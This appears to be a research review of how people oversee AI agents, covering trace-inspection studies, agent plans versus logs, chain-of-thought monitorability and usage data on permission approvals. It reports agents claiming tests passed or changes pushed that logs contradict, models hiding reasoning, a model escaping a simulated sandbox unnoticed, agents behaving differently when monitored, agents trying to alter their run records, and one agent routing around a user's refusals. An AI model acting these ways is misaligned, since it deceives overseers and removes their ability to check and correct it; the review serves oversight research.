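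*CONTRA* (2026) extends the tests to four agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including Edwards and Schuster's, often miss necessary questions. Its alternative looks for questions whose answers would change what the code does. With a limit of five questions, this method struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones for all four agents. The method's developers ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would make it more convincing.

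Agents also make decisions during a task that they never point out to the user. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. They cut off each record just before the objection and asked eight recent models to identify the decision the user should have checked. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1. Grouping related evidence in the record helped most of them, but the best score was still only 0.52. A model monitoring an agent could therefore point the user to some of these decisions but would miss many others.

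Most of these tests concern information that is missing rather than false. An agent could do perfectly on *Ambig-SWE* and still pay the thief.

### Skilled people and their own work

The people whose approvals matter most are often experienced, know the project well and will suffer if it goes wrong. None of these experiments had such people work on their own projects. Dissanayake and colleagues included advanced programmers, the closest match in skill, but gave them small, unfamiliar tasks. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so seemed to need less effort. The experiments may therefore underestimate what an expert would catch at work.

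These experiments may also overestimate how well people catch errors. Four of the six programming tasks contained a defect, and three of the six everyday tasks began with a flawed plan. Serious errors are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, and people who rarely find one have less reason to keep looking. An experiment that lasts an hour or two can't show how months of working with a reliable agent change a reviewer's habits, or test for the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

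In laboratory studies, researchers also decide how people will oversee the agent. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used several forms of oversight. A developer who does this might approve an edit without reading it because they intend to read all the changes later. That approval would count as a miss in Anthropic's trial if the command was dangerous. This is fair for a command that wipes a live database, since a later review wouldn't bring the data back, but it may be too harsh for an edit the developer can reverse.

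Interviews capture these habits but can't show how often people miss errors, because people don't know about the errors they missed. The confidence ratings in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that asking them to guess would not help much.

A company could adapt Anthropic's design to measure how often skilled developers catch fake commands at work. The design changed only the text of the prompt, so the company could show its developers an occasional fake command in their real projects, after telling them that it might. The fakes would have to be rare, or the developers would start looking for them. If each of 100 developers saw one a month and caught them about as often as the testers did, the company would know their miss rate to within about seven percentage points after the first month.

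## Tests of whether an agent's decisions can be inspected

A reviewer can judge only what the record of an agent's work shows. A finance manager who wants to know why the invoice agent paid a new account may be able to read the harness's log of the agent's tool calls, along with the stated plan, chain of thought and closing report that the model wrote.

| Record | What it contains | How it can mislead |
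|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The steps the agent intended to take | The agent may drop, add or change steps later |
| Log of tool calls | Each call, its inputs and usually its result | It gives no reasons, may be too long to read, and leaves out what the agent failed to do |
| Chain of thought | Text the model writes before it acts | It may omit whatever actually settled the decision |
| Closing report | The agent's account of what it did and achieved | It may skip important actions or present an outcome that nobody checked |

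All four can be accurate and still leave the manager uninformed. In the invoice example, the manager discovers the fraud only by connecting the change in the supplier's bank details to the email that requested it.

### What people miss in a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how well people find errors in an agent's trace. They used Microsoft's prototype, Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

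In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could see the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, and residency affects the price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

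Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check. Reading the trace could also mislead them. One participant read that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, but the cart held only two.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a "specification", which listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked summary and 15 with the specification. Each display was tested on different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the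 others.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed them little more than the series of steps, and a sensible series of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each one properly.

In the last study, the researchers compared the original display with one that combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

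| | Original display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary, with a small correction for small samples. People found errors about 41 seconds faster with the new display, and their times typically varied by about 62 seconds around the average, so g was roughly two-thirds. If one time were picked at random from each display, the new display's time would be shorter about two times in three. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

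These figures are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.65 runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no time saved. The interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero.

The published averages also imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display led to two more correct judgements only because people rejected fewer right answers. It therefore did not measurably help people catch errors, though it may have saved them some time, and it made them more confident when they were wrong.

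The way the checklists were made may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so they put a green tick next to any requirement that the agent's trace recorded as met. A tick next to "bank details verified" would reassure the finance manager whether or not the agent had verified anything. Participants could also repeat the task themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

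### Plans and reports compared with the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined what agents write, whereas the Microsoft studies tested the people who read it. They compared the agent's plan and closing report with the log across 5,851 coding sessions recorded by real developers. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, and Claude Code produced 83% of the sessions.

To make the three records comparable, the researchers sorted every planned step, logged action and claim into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how far each agent departed from its plan. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only read and edit it. Two of its three planned steps appear in the log in the right order, so its divergence is one-third. Divergence averaged 0.36 over the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, and agents abandoned 27.7%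 of their planned steps altogether.

Developers were just as likely to correct the code later when the agent had kept to its plan as when it had departed from it. Alerting the manager every time the invoice agent leaves its plan would therefore probably cause frequent interruptions and reveal little. An alert for one specific departure, such as an edit to bank details, could still be worthwhile.

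The closing reports referred to only 9.4% of the agents' actions, but this figure mostly reflects how short the reports were. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a typical report could cover no more than about 7% of a typical log. A claim such as "updated all the supplier records" might accurately describe dozens of actions and still count as covering only one.

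More worryingly, about a third of the claims concerned outcomes, which readers most need to check but often can't confirm from a log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared server, but its log contained no such command. A developer who read only these reports would have no reason to doubt either claim.

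Agents' reports also resembled the plan more the further the agents departed from it (a correlation of 0.55). When agents did what they had planned, the order of actions in their reports tended to fit the log slightly better than the plan. Accurate reports should resemble the plan less as agents depart from it, because the agents then have different actions to describe. So a report may be least reliable about an agent's steps when those steps would surprise the reader.

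This measure is coarse because it uses four claims per report and six types of action. It doesn't show that agents intend to mislead anyone, or that they get the final outcome wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't settle on a cause, but suggest that models may have learned to tell coherent stories or may start from the plan when writing a summary.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also got poor results when they tried to automate the checking. They had a language model decide whether the log supported each claim that simple matching couldn't settle, and compared a sample of 99 verdicts with a person's. The model accepted 66 of the claims, the person accepted 36, and the two agreed on only 55. These were the harder claims, so the numbers don't apply to reports in general, but a company that uses a model to check its agents' reports should expect it to accept too many claims. The researchers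 drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support.

### Finding choices the user never saw

A monitor that reads the whole record could look for consequential choices directly instead of checking the agent's account of them. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test this. One of its three parts consists of the 100 real coding sessions described earlier, in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided.

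In that part, monitors had to identify the decision and cite evidence. In one example, an agent's routine cleanup endangered saved data that the user wanted to keep. The eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. They also did worse on long records, which people are least able to read for themselves. The average for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

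The other two parts use software that the researchers altered or described incompletely:

- For 100 programs, they deleted a total of 484 conditions from the written requirements but left the code unchanged. Monitors had to find choices in the code that the requirements no longer settled. One such choice was how to score unanswered questions in a test, which can reverse a ranking. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.49 out of 1.
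- In 100 programs, they changed five behaviours so that each contradicted the documentation while all the existing tests still passed. The models scored between 0.13 and 0.69 for explaining what had changed.

Sun and colleagues also tried organising the record before a monitor reads it. Their software follows fixed rules to group each user request with the agent's actions and responses, and keeps a link to every original entry. This raised the share of sessions with correct evidence to between 37% and 61%. On the longest sessions, the share rose by about 11 percentage points. The method helped in most but not all cases, and some models found better evidence but understood the decision less well.

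Every real session in the test contained a decision worth checking, and the monitors' instructions stated this. In actual use, many sessions will contain no such decision, and people will soon learn to ignore a monitor that always flags one. The scores don't show how often monitors would flag a decision when there is none worth checking. Two language models graded much of the monitors' work, and their average scores for identifying the decision differed by almost 0.1, which is about as large as the differences between many of the monitors.

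The researchers then added their method to Codex as a reviewer and tried it on five research tasks. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five with the reviewer and in none without it. In one task, a test of the connection to an outside service had passed only because the program reused an old response. The cases show that such a reviewer can work, but they were drawn from documented problems, so they are weak evidence of how often it would work.

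### Does the written reasoning reflect what drove the action?

Unlike plans, logs and reports, a chain of thought can show why an agent acted, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the action. An agent that pays invoices might write that it paid one because the invoice matched an order, when the deciding factor was the word "urgent" in the email. To test this, someone could delete "urgent" and see whether the agent still pays.

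Researchers ran tests of this kind before agents were in wide use. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models often chose A for new questions even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied greatly between tasks, and on some tasks the written reasoning had little influence on the answer.

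More recent work focuses on monitorability, a more practical standard. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning that leaves out some of the causes of a bad action can still give a monitor enough information to stop it.

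How well monitoring works also depends on the question. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes asking why a model did something from asking what steps it took. For example, the log can help to establish whether the agent compared the new account number with a trusted record, but the log alone can't establish whether the agent paid because of instructions in the email. As the paper's title indicates, monitoring can fail even on tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning.

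Text that reveals harm is useless if the monitor misreads it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm. It recommends looking for the first condition that fails, because one failure can make several later measures look bad.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several organisations, called reading a model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour promising but imperfect, and warned that the method might be fragile. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that the method could catch far more misbehaviour than watching a model's actions and outputs alone.

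Most users can't read an agent's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed suppliers' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave customers only summaries, while some of Anthropic's most capable models omitted the reasoning by default. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and the typical entry was 40 characters long. A user such as a finance manager will usually have at most a summary, probably written by a model, so tests of monitorability mainly measure what developers and their automated monitors can learn.

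### Weaker monitoring in late 2026

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews and other sources to assess how oversight of AI systems was likely to change. They expected the foundations of this oversight to erode unless developers and governments acted. By December, AISI had its own tests, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

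One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads reasoning can't inspect thinking that never appears as text, and many of an office agent's decisions probably need no more than 40 minutes of a strong student's thinking.

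AISI also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models would do this unprompted.

In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI did not identify reached 32%. The Mythos 5.2 figure comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions. Monitoring actions can therefore still reveal a good deal, particularly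 when the harm takes many steps, but it is a poorer substitute for monitoring the model's reasoning than it used to be.

A model may also write differently when it knows it is being tested or monitored. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was present. Test results may therefore differ in either direction from what happens in ordinary work.

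AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it does harm. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it has seen no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. It tracked two things that are easier to measure than monitorability itself: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. Training with rewards or on text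 written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor in this way.

In March 2026, by contrast, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and took this as good news for safety. Further training after the initial stage appeared to make them worse at it. The November results suggest that some kinds of later training make models better at it, so developers can't count on that weakness to last.

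The link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning matters because developers are unlikely to give up better prediction, which is a basic aim of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures, as OpenAI has done. According to the post, both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond reading the chain of thought.

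Some evidence suggests that training can also restore monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its final output. This improved monitoring in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had shortened it. It also helped with models that had no such damage. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so it avoids the obvious risk of training a model to get favorable verdicts. It remains unclear whether a leading developer could use this method at full scale without making its models less capable.

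The same training improved probes, which are simple detectors that typically read a model's internal activity rather than its text. Probes could help when a model writes little down. But only someone with access to the model's internals can run them, so a company that rents an agent has to rely on its supplier.

### What a useful record needs

The display in the last Microsoft study listed the agent's assumptions and linked them to evidence, but people didn't find more errors with it than without it. A better record therefore won't make up for a reviewer who doesn't check. But much of that display repeated the agent's own account, and a company can design a display that doesn't do this, whatever the law requires it to log.

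The record should list the assumptions the agent made. Participants in the Microsoft studies praised these lists, and some used them to find errors. The invoice agent's list might include "I assumed that the supplier sent the note about new bank details", which is the sentence the finance manager most needs to read. But the agent may not recognise that it has assumed anything. Two participants suspected that a very short list was incomplete. Fixed rules in the harness can cover the predictable cases, for example by adding a line to the list whenever an agent acts on information from outside the company.

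The record should also include the options the agent rejected and the searches that found nothing. One participant complained that an agent's citations let people check only the path the agent had taken. If the agent looked for the new account number in the supplier's contract and didn't find it, the manager should know. The record also has to distinguish between finding no account number and finding a different one, because a contract with a different number is much stronger evidence of fraud than no contract at all. The harness can log the searches, but the model writes the agent's reasons for rejecting an option, and these may be no more faithful than the rest of its reasoning.

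Each claim in the closing report needs a link to evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that claims about actions and claims about outcomes need different links. "I paid the invoice" should link to the payment itself, while "the new bank details are correct" should link to the check that established this. They suggest marking any outcome that has no check in the log. In the invoice case, the only evidence for the new details would be the email that asked for the change. A manager who saw that might well have stopped the payment.

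Finally, the agent must not be able to edit the log. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter their own run records. Their reasoning still showed what they were doing, and METR, an outside research organisation, found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with its reasoning. But a company shouldn't depend on that, so the harness or a separate system should write the log where the agent has no permission to change or delete anything. Where possible, the log should also record the result as reported by the system that the action changed, such as the bank's confirmation of the amount and account, rather than the agent's description of it.

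## Usage records and interviews: how people oversee agents at work

An agent's log can also record when its users approved or refused a request, interrupted the agent, or turned off its requests. Companies that supply agents hold millions of these records, which come from ordinary work rather than experiments. Interviews and surveys help explain what people did, though they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

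### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sources. Claude Code supplied whole sessions, so the researchers could follow a task from start to finish. The company's API, which other businesses use to build agents on its models, supplied single tool calls from thousands of customers, which the researchers couldn't reliably join into sessions. For privacy reasons, they couldn't read the underlying records, so they had Claude, Anthropic's own model, classify them and checked its judgements against internal data where possible.

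People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic infers that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action beforehand.

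That explanation is plausible, but others could also fit the numbers. Users who approve every action can redirect the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

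In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% came from users who were correcting the agent or adding technical context it lacked. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Danger was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm. A rising rate of interruptions is therefore better evidence that people guide an agent's work than that they catch dangerous actions.

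Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reasons for stopping itself were to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops) and to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%). Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

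### What the tool calls reveal

Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made through the API. By its labels, a person took part in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper bound because the model's errors ran mostly in one direction. When the researchers checked its work, its judgements that nobody was involved were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It could make this mistake with an agent that screens messages for abuse, which reads text from people all day with nobody directing it. If one in ten of the model's judgements that a human was involved were wrong, the true share would be about 66%. The bound applies only to involvement that appeared in the data the model was given. A customer might review an agent's work later in its own systems, and Anthropic would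 have no record of that.

A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore be least involved in the tasks where an agent makes the most decisions.

The 0.8% figure for irreversible calls, about 8,000 of those sampled, also needs careful interpretation. If these calls occurred at random, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so a coding agent might make none in a week and a customer service agent dozens in a morning. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and long coding tasks count for more in the sample because they involve many calls. The model also classified each call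 separately, so it would probably have counted the invoice agent's change of bank details as reversible.

Claude's risk scores are even rougher. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude gave an average of 2.2 to a group of calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency by themselves, and 4.4 to a group in which they retrieved patients' medical records. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

### Requests that never reach a person

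By August 2026, many users no longer saw permission requests. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Among command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

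The 97% approval rate covers only requests that reached a person. It leaves out every command that users had approved in advance and every session without prompts, so it understates how much the agent does without anyone deciding at the time. Like any high approval rate, it also can't show whether users read what they approved.

Heavy use makes it harder to keep reading requests carefully. In a later report covering about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. At that rate, even ten requests an hour would mean 200 decisions a week.

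People do step in when they see a plan. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, and there is similar evidence in *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions with almost two million tool calls. The call that ends planning and begins execution made up 0.1% of all calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before the agent's turn ended. The paper takes this as a sign that users often interrupt there. The product's design encourages this, because the agent has to wait and the user has a whole proposal to react to.

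### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity tested.

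Users' choice of mode could account for this gap. Auto mode was still optional at the time, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anyone who followed that advice would do their most dangerous work under manual approval. Manual sessions might then end in serious harm more often, even if users reviewed well. Some users in manual mode may also have had broad rules, which auto mode suspends, that let the harmful command run without anyone approving it at the time.

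The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose manual and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, including 24 with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all of the harmful ones. If the systems flagged a total of 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged.

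The trial with 1,053 testers avoided both problems by presenting the same commands to people and to auto mode, and it also favoured auto mode. The flagged sessions add only a little to that evidence. The comparison would be much stronger if Anthropic assigned the mode at random and graded a sample of all sessions.

### Reviewers who approve more as they gain experience

Following the same people over time makes it easier to see whether they become less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who review code that agents submit to public software projects. Each had handled at least ten such submissions, and the study covered 11,429 of their reviews over about seven months in 2025. A review could approve the code, request changes or only leave comments.

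| | Reviewers' earliest reviews (first tenth) | Their latest reviews (last tenth) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The 14.5-point rise in approvals is the difference between the low and high ends of reviewers' experience. When Yu and colleagues instead split each reviewer's record in half, approvals rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The results roughly agree, since a steady 14.5-point rise would produce a gap of about 8 points between halves. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

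To check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human-written submissions and 30.7% of the agents'. By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' code. General leniency would have raised both rates. But this comparison covers reviewers as a group, and few individuals had reviewed enough code of both kinds for the researchers to make the same comparison within each person's reviews.

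Better agents could explain the pattern. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They offer two pieces of evidence that the reviewers changed. First, in a statistical model, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But each person's experience increases over time, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the model can't reliably separate the effects of experience and date. Second, people who reviewed several agents became more approving of three of them by similar amounts. But this would also happen if the three agents had improved at about the same pace.

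Approvals may also have risen because of learning. A reviewer who has seen thirty good changes from an agent has reason to trust the next one more, and teams may also have learned which tasks to give it. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But reviewers usually have less to write when they approve a change than when they object to it, so comments would fall as approvals rose under any of these explanations.

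The median time between submission and review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This probably reflects a longer queue rather than slower reading, and a longer queue gives reviewers a reason to hurry. The study therefore shows that approval of agents' code rises with experience, but not that reviewers miss more defects. Establishing that would require counting the defects found after approval.

### What developers check and what they skip

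Developers describe both reasoned trust and inattention. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. These developers put most of their effort into setting up the work and reviewing the finished code. They rarely watched the agent as it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. How closely they read the code depended on its purpose. One developer, working on part of a larger system, approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

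Reviewers found the work tiring because they hadn't written the code, there was a lot of it, and they had to reread it all after each correction in case something else had changed. They relied on four shortcuts, each of which can fail.

| Shortcut | Why developers use it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the plan as a guide to what the agent did | A plan is much shorter than the code | Agents often depart from their plans |
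| Treat passing tests as proof that the code works | Test results are quick to read | A defect can lie outside what the tests cover |
| Skim the code, summary or stated reasons | Obvious mistakes stand out | The agent's account can be coherent and wrong |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar material | The developer lacks the knowledge to check | Nobody is left who would recognise an error |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair for the first three when little is at stake. The fourth is more troubling because people rely on the agent most where they are least able to judge its work. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that theFIX lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when the results matched, although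 two agents can make the same mistake.

People also take shortcuts with permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Asked how they handled requests, with more than one answer allowed, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

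They checked most closely for possible damage. About 77% gave more scrutiny to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% to requests they hadn't expected. In addition, 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of the computer.

Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access. This is a sensible way to protect files, but it still let the invoice agent come across the thief's note.

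The interviewees said they skipped checks because there were too many requests, the requests looked alike, the agent was working in a sandbox where it could do little harm, or they faced a deadline. One practitioner with three hours to deliver something described having the agent generate it, testing that it worked and releasing it without reading anything. Another said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster.

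After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way. It may have found a legitimate alternative, as such agents are designed to do, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose that users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a finance manager who refuses to let an agent change a supplier's bank details presumably doesn't want it to create a new supplier record with the rejected details either.

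### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A developer may read an agent's code closely and still approve the commands it runs without checking them carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they reviewed agents' code and actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

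The 61% figure may overstate the problem, because the survey listed seven types of action and counted developers who were lax about any one of them. The share who often approved actions without close review was highest for internet access and connected tools (36%) and lowest for letting an agent read passwords and other secrets (21%). Some of those approvals will have been sensible, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code afterwards won't reveal it. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

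Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and face more approval requests, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

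How much freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they granted, and differences between activities, such as testing or security work, explained 2.1%. If a company leaves permissions to individual habit, two employees doing the same job may therefore run quite different risks. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards, and they often reviewed actions less closely.

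The reasons these developers gave for intervening match Anthropic's records. They intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than the other problems, but in both sources people mostly intervene to get the work right.

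More people reported supervising agents live in two surveys than in the Microsoft interviews. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents reported interrupting or redirecting agents. Agents were doing longer tasks by 2026, which gives people more to watch. Respondents may also have overstated how closely they supervise. Both surveys used volunteers, and Wu and colleagues had to discard 380 of 583 submissions, including many completed suspiciously fast and five from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models.

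Although 83% of the developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Of those who answered a question about what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 66% chose more reliable work, and 59% chose firmer limits, more visible actions or mistakes that are easier to undo. These improvements would help even users who don't read every request, which may be why they appeal to people who know they skip some.

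### Which tasks people want to keep

Most of this evidence comes from software development, where people chose to use agents and can usually test the results. Surveys cover a wider range of work, but their questions are mostly about agents that respondents have never used.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. The workers first considered whether they enjoyed each task and feared losing their job, then rated how much they wanted an AI system to do the whole task for them. The average rating was favourable for 46.1% of tasks. Workers most often wanted this to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks were rated favourably on average, and several workers said they would accept help with organising their work but not with creating it.

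Workers and 52 AI experts also rated how much human involvement each task needed, on a scale from none to continuous. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9% and a lower one for the rest. The question was how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". Shao and colleagues describe the workers' ratings as the involvement they desire, but a worker can believe that a task needs human involvement without wanting to provide it. The experts judged the technology of early 2025, so the gap may well be wider now.

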